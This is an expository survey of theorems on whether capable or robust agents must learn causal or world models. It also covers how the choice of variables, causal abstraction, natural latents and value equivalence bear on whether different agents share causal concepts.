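The same limit holds for P(X ≤ k*). By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that X is t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same is true for t or more below. Together, these limits imply that k* lies within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. Since X has mean mP and standard deviation √(mP(1 − P)), dividing by m gives a limit on the error of the estimate k*/m.

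Each try uses two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the button adds one more. The depth is therefore n = 2m + 1, and the bound becomes

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.097 at n = 51 (25 tries) and 0.031 at n = 501 (250 tries). The errors in the example were 0.02, so the bound is conservative.

Greater depth can make up for poor performance. The bound is the same for a perfect agent at depth 51 as for an agent at depth 501 that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could. Richens and colleagues infer that even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

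The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the door opens only 1% of the time, 25 tries will most likely produce no openings, so a perfect robot presses green for every k, just as it would if the door never opened. Its choices would not reveal that the door can open until the goal had 69 tries, or depth 139. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited depth or some regret need not learn every low-probability transition. This limitation is serious when the rare events are the dangerous ones.

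The theorem compares the agent with the best possible agent in the real environment, so the recovered model is approximately true. Richens and colleagues point out that one can instead assume only that the agent acts sensibly given its own beliefs about the environment. The same procedure then recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are correct.

### Goals that concern only the next step

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method would give one either. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be perfect even though its policy implies no bound on any transition probability.

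Suppose pushing opens the door with probability 0.3 and pulling opens it with probability 0.1. An agent that wants the door open at the next step should push. It should also push if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. For each immediate goal, the agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then optimal for immediate goals, so the policy gives no information about those effects. The result also holds without ties between actions. We can modify any environment where the actions differ so that a random event usually overrides the agent and picks the next state with fixed probabilities. Making the override more likely can bring the transition probabilities as close as we like to these fixed ones, without changing the ranking of the actions for any immediate goal.

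The agent in the 2024 theorem also makes only one decision, but it does need a model. The observer in that theorem can mix interventions in known proportions, whereas an observer with one fixed environment and only immediate goals has no known probability to compare with the unknown one. In the door example, the known probability came from the count of openings in 25 tries.

### New goals compared with changed environments

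An agent can pursue every goal perfectly in a fixed environment without knowing what causes what. Richens and colleagues consider a state made up of two variables, X and Y, that change at the same step. Suppose an action redraws both with the probabilities in the previous section's table, so both are 0 with probability 0.35, for example. The chance of achieving any goal about X and Y depends only on the four numbers in that table, so the agent does not need to know whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

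If somebody else then sets X to 0, the agent does need to know which variable causes the other, because Y = 0 has probability 0.7 if X causes Y and 0.4 if Y causes X. An agent therefore needs to know the arrows between simultaneous variables to cope with changed environments, but not to cope with new goals.

The gap would close if the agent had an action that set X directly, because the effect of that action on Y would be one of the transition probabilities the agent has to learn. The gap might also close if the steps were so short that X visibly changed before Y. When only its goals vary, an agent can safely ignore the effects of changes that it cannot make itself.

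Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Their argument shows that changed environments require some knowledge that new goals don't, but the sprinkler example suggests that the reverse can also be true once actions have effects. A controller that is robust for one utility needs to know only that the sprinkler raises the chance of wet grass by 0.8 on dry days. An agent that can also pursue goals such as "run the sprinkler on 25 dry days and get wet grass at most k times" has to know that the chance of wet grass when the sprinkler runs is 0.9 and not 1.

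### Average performance and random choices

All these results assume the agent does reasonably well at every goal, but real agents fail completely at some. Richens and colleagues' experiment in a 20-state environment suggested that good average performance might be enough. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University proved a version of this that also covers agents that choose at random.

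The proof begins with an exact formula for the regret on a single either-or goal. Let w be the probability that the agent picks the less likely alternative, and let g be the amount by which the probability of the better alternative exceeds 1/2. Then

regret = w × 4g/(1 + 2g).

If the better alternative has a 70% chance, then g = 0.2, and an agent with a regret of 0.05 picks the wrong one less than 9% of the time. If the better alternative has a 51% chance, an agent could pick the wrong one every time and have a regret of only 0.04. Low regret therefore guarantees good choices only when one alternative is clearly better. The observer estimates P by adding up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all values of k. For a perfect agent, this is equivalent to finding the value of k at which the choice changes.

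Bounding only the average regret gives a weaker guarantee. In the worst-case theorem, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer, whatever the value of δ. Nayebi's error bound includes a term that is at least as large as the average regret and does not shrink with longer goals. An average regret of 0.05 could mean that the agent fails completely at one goal in twenty, and giving it longer goals will not reveal what it never learned about the transitions involved in the goals it fails.

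In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) kept the worst-case assumption and extended the theorem to agents that choose at random. The proof needs δ to be below 1/2. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the green and red buttons succeeds half the time, so its relative failure rate is never above 1/2, and its choices contain no information about the door. An agent that never randomizes cannot keep its failure rate down this way, so the original theorem works for any δ below 1. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.18 for 25 tries and 0.043 for 250, compared with 0.097 and 0.031 for an agent that does not randomize.

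Nayebi shows that the recovered probabilities are enough to answer questions about interventions, provided that choosing an action is itself an intervention, meaning that nothing else influences both the choice and its result. Counterfactual questions cannot be answered from them, even if the agent is perfect.

Suppose that pushing and pulling each open the door half the time, and that the robot has just pushed without success. If the door sticks so that exactly one of the two actions works at any moment, pulling would certainly have worked. If instead the lock is jammed half the time, and both actions fail when it is jammed and work when it isn't, pulling would certainly have failed. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so they don't determine whether pulling would have worked. They would do so only in a deterministic environment.

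### Agents that see only part of the environment

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn about things it cannot see. Two of the 2026 papers give answers that at first seem to conflict.

Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds if the agent sees only part of the environment, or none of it. A blind robot, for example, cannot tell when it is at the door, but it has no time limit. If it moves and acts at random, it will eventually push the door 25 times, and the number of openings has the same probabilities as for a robot that can see. Again, only the first decision, between green and red, matters. To choose well, the blind robot has to know how often the door opens, although it may never find out that it has succeeded.

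The result depends on goals that refer to the true state of the environment, so somebody other than the agent must be able to check whether they are met. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be perfect without knowing anything. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result, because wandering at random would no longer be the best policy.

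Nayebi uses goals about observations, which are closer to the situation of an agent that has to judge its own success. Given its past actions and observations and a fixed sequence of future actions, the agent bets on whether the observations that follow will fall in a certain set. An agent with low average regret usually bets correctly when the probability is not close to 50%.

But these bets do not reveal the probabilities, because an agent should make the same bet whether an event's chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi constructs two environments, each with four hidden states, in which the probabilities after a certain history differ but the best bet is always the same. In the blind robot's case, a count of events that only someone else could see provided the missing information.

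Nayebi's solution is to replace the bet against the event with a lottery ticket that has a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers a 70% ticket to the bet but prefers the bet to a 60% ticket, the event has a probability between the two. With K evenly spaced tickets and an average regret of r, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities is at most

2r + 1/(4K²).

With ten tickets, the bound allows a typical error of 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for an agent with an average regret of just 0.01. An agent has to be extremely good before the bound guarantees that an observer can recover precise probabilities from it.

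The result on memory does not require the observer to recover any probabilities. Suppose a robot turns left or right to reach one of two identical doors, with a battery charger behind the left door 90% of the time and behind the right door 10% of the time. Once there, it sees only the door and must bet on whether a charger is behind it. If it does not remember which way it turned, it has to make the same bet at both doors. Either bet is right 90% of the time at one door and 10% at the other, so the robot's average regret is about 0.44. A robot with lower average regret must retain some trace of which way it turned.

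Nayebi proves the general version. If an agent's memory is the same after two histories, but the best bets after them are clearly different, its regret cannot fall below a certain level. Nayebi applies this to lasting conditions that the agent cannot observe directly, and compares the memory they require to emotion. The proof supports only the claim that the agent must keep track of such conditions when its best choice depends on them.

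### Simpler goals and single transitions

The goals in the 2025 proof are very long when written out in full. Twenty-five tries have about 34 million possible sequences of outcomes, and the either-or goal lists each sequence as a separate alternative. Cifuentes shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough, such as "the door opens r times in a row or stays shut s times in a row".

If the door opens on a single try with probability P = 0.3, it stays shut three times in a row with probability 0.343 and four times in a row with probability 0.240. A perfect robot would therefore choose three failures over one opening, but one opening over four failures. These two choices alone place P between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the earlier bound's 1/√n. This holds for agents that see the whole state, do not randomize and have δ below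 1/2.

The weakness of these goals is that an agent can hardly ever achieve them. With the original either-or goal, the best chance of success is never below 1/2, whereas a run of a hundred failures has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Since δ is relative to the best achievable probability, the theorem requires the agent to choose well even between outcomes this unlikely, and nobody could verify by trial that it does.

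In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to requiring competence at every goal. An online shopping agent may depend entirely on a few steps, such as logging in and submitting the order, and can be wrong about much else without harm. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, every imperfect agent of a certain type exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

However, this type includes only agents that never randomize and that decide from the current state and the goal alone, with no memory of what they have already done. Such an agent cannot follow the instruction to press the green button in a room and later come back and press the red one, because it presses the same button on every visit. The result therefore has little bearing on agents with memory. For them, a better reason for doubt is that shortfalls multiply. An agent that achieves each of 22 independent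 sub-goals with 90% of the best possible probability achieves the whole series with less than 10% of the best possible probability for the series. This threatens the 2025 theorem less than it seems to, because the theorem's proof uses only the either-or goals, where almost everything depends on the first choice.

Lu and colleagues examine one transition at a time. Their goals ask for exactly r openings in m tries or exactly r + 1. A perfect agent prefers r + 1 when P is greater than (r + 1)/(m + 1), so its choices locate P between two neighbouring marks on a scale with m + 1 divisions. For an agent that does not randomize and has a δ below 1/2 on these goals, the error is at most

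1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.050 for 25 tries, about half the earlier bound, and 0.029 for 250. But the second term contributes 0.026 however many tries there are, so the earlier bound is tighter for very long goals.

A more basic limit is that their certification procedure takes the true value of P as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. It can therefore certify what an agent knows about a transition only if people have already measured that transition, which may be enough for a login page.

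### What each theorem assumes and recovers

| Theorem | What the agent does well | Other main assumptions | What an observer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | One decision under all mixtures of local interventions, with regret up to δ | The decision does not affect the environment; the observer knows the utility and the variables | An approximate causal graph and tables for the upstream variables |
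| Ceriscioli and Mohan (workshop version) | The same, but perfectly; the decision may affect the environment | The observer also knows the causal surroundings of the decision and the tables of its direct effects | The remaining arrows and the other upstream tables |
| Richens and colleagues, main theorem | Every goal up to depth n, with δ below 1 | The agent sees the whole state and does not randomize | Transition probabilities, but not arrows between simultaneous variables |
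| Richens and colleagues, immediate goals | Every goal about the next step, perfectly | The agent sees the whole state | No limits on any transition probability |
| Nayebi, full view | Either-or goals on average; random choices allowed | The agent sees the whole state | Transition probabilities on average, with an error that depth cannot remove |
| Nayebi, partial view | Bets about future observations, on average | To recover probabilities, the observer must offer lotteries with known odds | Probabilities of future observations; some distinctions the agent must remember |
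| Cifuentes, random choices and partial view | Every goal up to a given depth, with δ below 1/2 | Goals refer to true states; no time limit | Transition probabilities |
| Cifuentes, simpler goals | Goals with two alternatives, with δ below 1/2 | The agent sees the whole state and does not randomize | Transition probabilities, with an error of about (log n)/n |
| Lu and colleagues | Goals about one transition, with δ below 1/2 | The agent sees the whole state and does not randomize; certification requires the true probability | The probability of that transition |

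## Whether different agents must use the same causal concepts

All the theorems so far start from a list of variables or states that the analyst chose in advance, as in the clinic example. Whether capable agents must share causal concepts depends on what "share" means. It could mean that they agree about what would happen after any intervention on a given list of variables, that they divide the world into the same variables when nobody gives them a list, or that each has internal parts that stand for those variables. The 2024 theorem shows only that robust agents share causal concepts in the first sense.

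### Agreement on a given list

If two agents satisfy the conditions of the 2024 theorem for the same list, every probability an observer recovers from either agent is within a known margin of the true one, so the two recovered models must be similar. In the earlier example with X and Y, an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 could lead the observer to any estimate between 0.67 and 0.74. The estimates from two such agents can therefore differ by at most 0.07, and those from two perfect agents must be identical. If the agents have different utilities, this agreement is guaranteed only for the variables upstream of both utilities.

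The analyst chooses the list of variables. The policy oracle receives interventions on those variables, and the algorithm fills in tables only for them. Richens and Everitt mention a change in the set of environment variables as an example of a shift that is not naturally an intervention, so their theorem doesn't cover such a change.

An observer could run the procedure twice on the same agent and get two different causal models. A farmer asked about rainfall, soil moisture and yield reveals one model, and the same farmer asked about good seasons, debts and family income reveals another. Both models could be accurate, but each expresses the farmer's beliefs in the questioner's terms. If two farmers' answers agree when the questioner uses the same variables, we know that both can answer in those terms, but not which terms they would use unprompted.

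### Behaviour and internal structure

The observer in these theorems sees only what the agent does, and quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In the example with X and Y, the observer applied do(X = 0) with probability q and do(Y = 1) otherwise. One agent might store the probability 0.7, multiply it by q, and guess that Y = 0 when the product exceeds 1/2. Another might store only the number 5/7 and guess 0 whenever q is larger. The two agents always make the same guess, so the observer recovers 0.7 from both, although nothing in the second agent represents the probability of Y.

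The difference would matter if the utility changed. If a correct guess of 0 became worth twice as much as a correct guess of 1, the first agent could work out that it should now guess 0 whenever q is above 10/21. The second would keep using 5/7 until somebody replaced that number. The 2024 theorem holds the utility fixed, so it doesn't distinguish these agents. Economists face the same limit when they fit a utility function to someone's choices. A function will fit if the choices are consistent enough, but this doesn't show that the person stores utilities and calculates with them.

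This objection applies more to the titles of the two papers than to their theorems. Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, which is true of both agents above. Richens and colleagues leave open how an agent uses the information in its policy, and make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They want to recover how the environment really behaves, not the subjective model that generates the agent's actions.

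An observer working from behaviour alone doesn't need access to the agent's internals. But an agent might have an accurate model and plan badly with it, in which case the observer would learn less than the agent knows.

Researchers with access to a network's internals can look for a pattern that tracks something such as the position on a game board, then alter it and check whether the network plays as if the board had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning, because assuming sensible behaviour under interventions is close to assuming a causal model. The warning applies to anyone who assumes that behaviour, but this experiment tests for it, and the test can fail. A successful test is evidence that the network uses the pattern, and the policy alone could not provide that evidence.

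### The same world in different variables

We can describe the world of X and Y in another way without losing anything. Let Z = X XOR Y, which means that Z is 0 when X and Y are equal and 1 when they differ. Anyone who knows X and Z can work out Y. With the same probabilities as before, the four possible states are:

| X | Y | Z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
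| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

Suppose one agent thinks in terms of X and Y, and another in terms of X and Z. In the original world, where X causes Y, the second agent also has a correct causal network, in which X causes Z. The probability that Z = 0 is 0.7 under do(X = 0) and 0.9 under do(X = 1).

An intervention that is local for one agent may not be local for the other. For the second agent, do(Z = 0) fixes one variable. In the first agent's terms, it means "set Y equal to X", which isn't local because the value given to Y depends on X. Similarly, do(Y = 0) is local for the first agent but means "set Z equal to X" for the second. Robustness to all local interventions therefore depends on which variables are used to describe the system.

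The difference matters little in this world. "Set Y equal to X" creates no loop in the first network, so it is a soft intervention, and by Theorem 3 the first agent's model is enough to handle it. The agents have the same information in different variables, so an observer could translate either agent's model into the other's.

Their graphs might even have different arrows and both be correct. If the numbers are changed so that Y equals X 70% of the time, whatever the value of X, the first agent needs an arrow from X to Y. But Z = 0 now has probability 0.7 whether X is 0 or 1, so the second agent's graph has no arrow.

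Translation fails in the rival world, where Y causes X and the records are the same as in the table. "Set Y equal to X" would create a loop there. Also, no network over X and Z correctly predicts what happens when somebody sets X and leaves Y alone. Under do(X = 0), the probability that Z = 0 is 0.4, because Y = 0 that often. A network with an arrow from X to Z would predict 0.7, the frequency in the records where X = 0. A network with an arrow from Z to X, or with no arrow, would predict 0.8, the frequency in the records overall. The 2024 theorem assumes that the listed variables form a causal network, so it would not apply to X and Z in this world. That assumption restricts the choice of variables only in some worlds.

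This change of variables does not affect the 2025 theorem. Its goals are defined over sets of whole states, and using X and Z instead of X and Y only renames the four states. Agents that satisfy the theorem's conditions must agree on the transition probabilities between these states, whichever pair of variables they use. The two descriptions differ only in the arrows between simultaneous variables, which the theorem does not determine.

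### Whether some variables are the right ones

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (2007), raised the general problem with an example of two particles on a line. One description gives their positions, P₁ and P₂. Another gives the mixtures C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂, which determine the positions. Changing only one variable in either description requires a coordinated change to both variables in the other. Suppose that P₁ = 2 and P₂ = 3, so that C = 7 and D = 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. Setting C to 4 while leaving D at 8 requires moving the first particle to 0 and the second to 4.

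Spirtes considers an argument that the positions are the real variables because nobody could reliably change C alone. The particles are in different places, so changing C alone would require coordinating two distant events at the same instant, which would take a signal faster than light. Spirtes gives two replies. First, a prediction about an intervention holds even if the intervention happens by accident, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could produce it reliably. Second, most of the variables scientists argue about do not occupy separate places. Inflation and gross domestic product are properties of the same economy, and a drug might change one mixture of two substances in the blood as easily as another.

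The second reply seems stronger. An agent gains little by preparing for interventions that almost never happen. So where physics makes one class of changes much more common than others, robust agents have a reason to use variables that make those changes simple. In medicine or economics, physics is much less help in choosing variables.

Every correlation in a causal network must also come from an arrow or a common cause, which rules out some mixtures. If the two positions are independent and equally variable, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither affects the other and nothing else causes both. But the sum and the difference of the positions are uncorrelated. In Spirtes's example, where the positions follow normal distributions, the sum and the difference are fully independent, so they meet this requirement as well as the positions do.

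Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extended Spirtes's result to linear causal models in general, and asked whether the possibility of intervening or a preference for simpler systems could help select the variables. The title refers to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence alone doesn't explain why we should expect the next one to be green.

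Simplicity does help us choose variables in another of Spirtes's examples, where A causes B. If we describe that system with 2A + B and A + 2B instead, the single arrow becomes a feedback loop between the two new variables, so A and B look like the better choice. With X, Y and Z, which description is simpler depends on the probabilities. In the original table, both descriptions need one arrow. When Y equals X 70% of the time, the description with X and Z needs no arrows and is simpler. When Y is 0 in 70% of cases regardless of X, the description with X and Y is simpler. Two agents that both prefer simpler descriptions could therefore settle on different variables if they learned in different environments.

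Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, argue for a less demanding standard, under which models need to agree only up to differences that don't matter for the task. In their example, a robot handles a red block and a blue block. Two models might store the blocks in opposite slots and still make identical predictions and decisions, so requiring the models to be equal would be pointless. How much the models can differ depends on what we assume about the data. One result they cite recovers hidden variables only up to an arbitrary invertible linear mixture, which would not distinguish P₁ and P₂ from C and D. Under stronger assumptions, the variables can only be reordered, rescaled and shifted, which rules out such mixtures.

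### Variables that are too coarse

The descriptions so far keep all the information. A coarser description loses some, and an intervention may then have no single effect. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), give a hypothetical example with two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which tends to cause heart disease, and HDL, which tends to prevent it. Each is either low or high, and the risk of heart disease is:

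| | LDL low | LDL high |
|---|---|---|
| HDL low | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| HDL high | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Researchers who don't know about the two kinds of cholesterol measure only the total, which is low when both are low, high when both are high, and medium otherwise. If a treatment sets the total to medium, the risk of heart disease might be 10% or 80%, depending on which kind it leaves high. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, so the records would show heart disease in 61% of people with a medium total, which is neither treatment's risk. A randomized trial would give a definite figure for the drug it tested, but it wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on the total could have the opposite effect on heart disease. Something like this happened in practice. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), some diet experiments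 found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found that it increased it.

This ambiguity limits how well an agent can do. Suppose an agent has to predict whether a patient will have heart disease, and knows only that somebody has set total cholesterol to medium. Predicting disease gives a regret of 0.8 if the risk is 10%, and predicting no disease gives a regret of 0.6 if the risk is 80%. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by predicting disease with probability 3/7, which gives a regret of about 0.34 in both cases. An agent that does better than this under both treatments must distinguish between them, so total cholesterol cannot be its only concept of cholesterol. Competence narrows the choice of variables here by ruling out concepts too coarse for the changes the agent faces.

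One common response is to accept a variable as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined, a constraint that *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses. Total cholesterol fails this test. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) concludes from a version of the example that there may be no adequate causal graph over total cholesterol and heart disease. The two are correlated, so the graph needs an arrow, but an arrow in either direction gives wrong predictions for some of the interventions considered. A procedure that always returns a graph would therefore return a wrong one in this case.

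Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that setting total cholesterol to medium has a single effect on heart disease. The risk is now 10% when the total is low, 30% when it is medium and 80% when it is high, whichever kind of cholesterol is responsible. Setting the total to medium still has no single effect on another disease in their example, which affects 20% of people with low HDL and 90% of those with high HDL.

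An agent that only predicts heart disease could now do so perfectly from total cholesterol, while one that only predicts the other disease would need only HDL. Neither could work out the other's variable from its own, because a medium total can occur with high or low HDL, and high HDL can occur with a medium or high total. The agents would have different concepts even though both would be right about the same patients.

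### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model correctly summarises a finer one. We can intervene in the fine model and then summarise the outcome, or we can make the corresponding intervention directly in the coarse model. If the results always match, *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* calls the coarse model an exact transformation of the fine one. With the second set of risks, raising HDL alone produces a medium total and a 30% risk of heart disease, and setting the total to medium in the coarse model also gives 30%. With the first set, a single intervention in the coarse model would have to match both 10% and 80%, so no exact transformation exists.

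In other words, all the fine-grained states that the coarse model groups together must have the same effects. Researchers call this the abstract invariance condition, and it is very strict. If we drew the four risks in the cholesterol table at random from a smooth distribution, the chance that the two medium cases had exactly the same risk would be zero, just as the exceptions to the 2024 theorem, which holds for "almost all" environments, have probability zero. Useful coarse concepts are therefore nearly always approximations. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025), which also uses cholesterol as its example, is an attempt to do without the condition.

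In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern proposed several stricter definitions of abstraction. One of them, constructive abstraction, divides the fine-grained variables into separate groups and builds each coarse variable from only one group. Total cholesterol can meet this condition because it depends on HDL and LDL, and no other variable in the coarse model depends on either. If we start from X and Y, the rule excludes X and Z as the coarse variables, because both depend on X. But if we start from X and Z, the same rule excludes X and Y. Someone therefore has to choose the fine-grained description before the definition can determine which coarse variables are allowed.

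If two agents' models are both exact abstractions of the same fine-grained model, they cannot contradict each other about any intervention and outcome that both cover. This kind of agreement is useful, and it doesn't require the models to share any variables. The agents with total cholesterol and HDL would agree in this way.

### Agents with minimal memories

One theorem does imply that different agents must have matching internal states. Nayebi derives it in *What Capable Agents Must Know* from the result that agents betting on future observations must remember what affects their bets. With a margin γ of 0.2, for example, an event is likely after a given history if its probability is at least 0.7, unlikely if it is at most 0.3, and otherwise too close to call. The history's profile is the list of these labels for every event the agent might have to bet on.

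The theorem needs four assumptions:

- Both agents face the same bets after the same histories.
- Each agent's memory allows an average regret as close to zero as we like.
- Each memory is minimal, meaning that it never distinguishes two histories with the same profile.
- Whenever two histories have different profiles, the bets include some event that is likely after one and unlikely after the other.

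The result on memory shows that regret cannot approach zero if an agent merges two histories with different profiles. Minimality means that the agent does not separate histories with the same profile. Each agent must therefore group the histories exactly by profile, so the two memories can differ only in how they label the groups.

The theorem applies only where the bets that separate histories are clear-cut, which makes the fourth assumption stronger than it looks. For example, three doors might hide a charger with probability 90%, 50% and 10%, and the only bet might be whether a charger is there. The first two doors have different profiles, but no event is likely at one and unlikely at the other, so the theorem doesn't apply. The second and third assumptions can also conflict. If the probabilities at two doors are 60% and 40%, both are too close to 50% to count as likely or unlikely, so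 a minimal memory has to merge the doors. The agent then has to bet the same way at both, which gives it an average regret of about 0.17 on that bet.

Minimality is also a strong assumption to make about a real agent. One robot might remember the colour of a door and another the sound of its hinge, even if no bet ever depends on either. Low regret is compatible with such extra distinctions.

Even with all four assumptions, the agents need not share variables. If the bets require them to distinguish all four states in the table above, one could store X and Y and the other X and Z, because both pairs identify the same four states. The theorem establishes only that the agents group histories in the same way, which is a stronger result than agreement in behaviour. Nayebi relates this result to the measured similarity between trained networks, though these networks need not have minimal memories.

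### Natural latents

Wentworth, who repaired the good regulator theorem, and David Lorell have proposed a condition under which agents should arrive at the same hidden variable. They assume that two agents agree about the probabilities of everything they can observe, but may explain those observations with different hidden variables. Suppose a coin has a hidden bias, so that it lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agents see two batches of 25 tosses. Once we know the bias, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second. We can also infer the bias from either batch alone by checking whether most tosses landed heads, with less than a one in a million chance of error. A hidden variable with these two properties is called a natural latent.

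To see why this forces agreement, suppose one agent has a variable R that either batch determines exactly. Suppose the other agent has a variable M, and the two batches are independent once we know M. Given M, the value of R calculated from the first batch is then independent of the value calculated from the second. But the two values are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. So each value of M determines the value of R. If both agents' variables have both properties, each determines the other, and they differ only in their labels. Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions, because in practice a batch of tosses leaves some chance of error.

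When a natural latent exists, this is an impressive amount of agreement, and it requires no assumption about the agents' goals or memories. But often no natural latent exists. In the table of X and Y, all four combinations are possible, so only a constant can be determined from X alone and also from Y alone, and a constant doesn't explain why X and Y are correlated.

The result also requires the agents to divide their observations into the same parts. Suppose a third agent records the first batch of coin tosses and which tosses in the second batch match the corresponding tosses in the first. This is the XOR description again, and it loses no information. But tosses match 82% of the time with either type of coin, so the record of matches alone contains no information about the type. The type of coin is therefore not a natural latent for this agent.

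## What an agent's causal model and its preferences reveal about each other

Wentworth and Lorell's result on natural latents holds whatever the agents want, whereas the 2024 theorem guarantees agreement only on variables upstream of both utilities, so the scope of that agreement depends on the agents' preferences.

### Different goals, different models

Suppose five variables describe a valley, and rain starts two chains of events:

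rain → soil moisture → harvest

rain → river level → flood

One agent decides each year whether to insure a crop, and its utility depends on that decision and the harvest. Another decides whether to insure a house, and its utility depends on that decision and whether it floods. Insurance doesn't change the weather, so both tasks are unmediated. The first agent has to model rain, soil moisture and harvest, and the second rain, river level and flood. The theorem guarantees only that their models agree about how often it rains. The first agent could believe that the river never floods and still have zero regret under every mixture of local interventions.

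Any cause of an upstream variable is itself upstream, so if two agents must both model a variable, they must also both model everything that causes it. For example, if an ocean current affected the rain, both insurers would have to model that effect.

The causal model an agent must learn also depends on what the agent observes. Suppose the crop insurer can check the river level before it decides, but not the rain or the soil. A high river is evidence of rain, so the river level is now causally upstream of the crop insurer's utility, like the headache in the clinic. The two insurers' models must also agree on how the river responds to rain, though the crop insurer can still ignore floods.

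An observer can learn a little about an agent's goals from what the agent doesn't know. If we are sure an agent is robust in pursuing its goal, whatever that goal is, and its decisions carry no information about floods, then floods can hardly matter to its utility. Knowledge of floods is much weaker evidence that they do matter, because an agent can know about floods without caring about them.

### Models that only predict value

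Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect reward over time, have used the link between goals and models to make models smaller. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity shouldn't try to predict everything. A model used only for planning has to predict only value, the total future reward the agent can expect from each state.

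To evaluate a policy π, a planner starts with a rough estimate v of the value of every state and repeatedly improves it with the update

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)].

A is the action the policy takes in state s, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if this update has the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

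Suppose a delivery robot can take a faulty lift that stops at the hall with probability 0.2, the kitchen with probability 0.6 and the garden with probability 0.2. There are no parcels in the hall, 5 in the kitchen and 10 in the garden, and the robot values each place by the number of parcels there. The expected value of taking the lift is 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5. A model in which the lift always stops at the kitchen also gives 5, and so does a model in which it stops at the hall or the garden with equal probability. Both models give the correct expected value even though they are badly wrong about where the robot will end up.

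Then somebody removes the parcels from the garden. The lift is now worth 3, but the two wrong models predict 5 and 0. If the robot could collect 4 parcels by staying where it is, the first wrong model would lead it to take the lift when it shouldn't. The garden's value has changed even though the robot's goal hasn't. Value equivalence doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem because a model that predicts value well enough in one environment may fail in another, and an agent that has to cope with many changes needs the actual probabilities.

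Grimm and colleagues similarly prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true model is left. In the lift example, the old and new parcel counts are already enough to determine all three probabilities, given that they must sum to 1.

Value equivalence takes more functions to determine the model of a larger environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 state-action pairs. Each pair has 19 free transition probabilities, since the twentieth follows from the others, so the whole model has 1,900. Each new function adds at most one equation per pair, or 100 in all, so a planner needs at least 19 different functions before value equivalence determines the whole model.

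Grimm and colleagues also show that the usual way of learning a model, choosing the one that makes the observed transitions most likely, can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. They suggest that their principle helps explain the success of systems such as MuZero, which learned chess and Go without access to the rules. A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), describes the advantage as being free to ignore aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

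### How much one optimal policy reveals

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) quantifies what an observer can learn about an environment from a single policy. The policy is optimal for one reward in one fixed environment, and the reward depends only on the state. If the environment has n states and the agent has m actions, the policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the transition probabilities, whatever the reward, unless the reward is the same in every state.

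In the smallest case, there are two rooms, and an agent can push or pull a lever in either one. It gets a reward whenever it is in the second room, so the best action in each room is the one more likely to lead there. An observer who sees the best policy learns which action that is in each room, which makes two bits, but doesn't learn how likely either action is to work. The same limit applies to goals that concern only the next step.

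The general proof relies on symmetry. An agent that picks one of m actions in each of n states has mⁿ possible policies. If one policy is optimal in an environment, swapping the effects of its actions with those of a second policy wherever the two differ gives an equally likely environment where the second is optimal. Each policy is therefore equally likely to be optimal, and ties have zero probability. An observer who learns the optimal policy learns which of mⁿ equally likely groups the environment belongs to, which is log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information.

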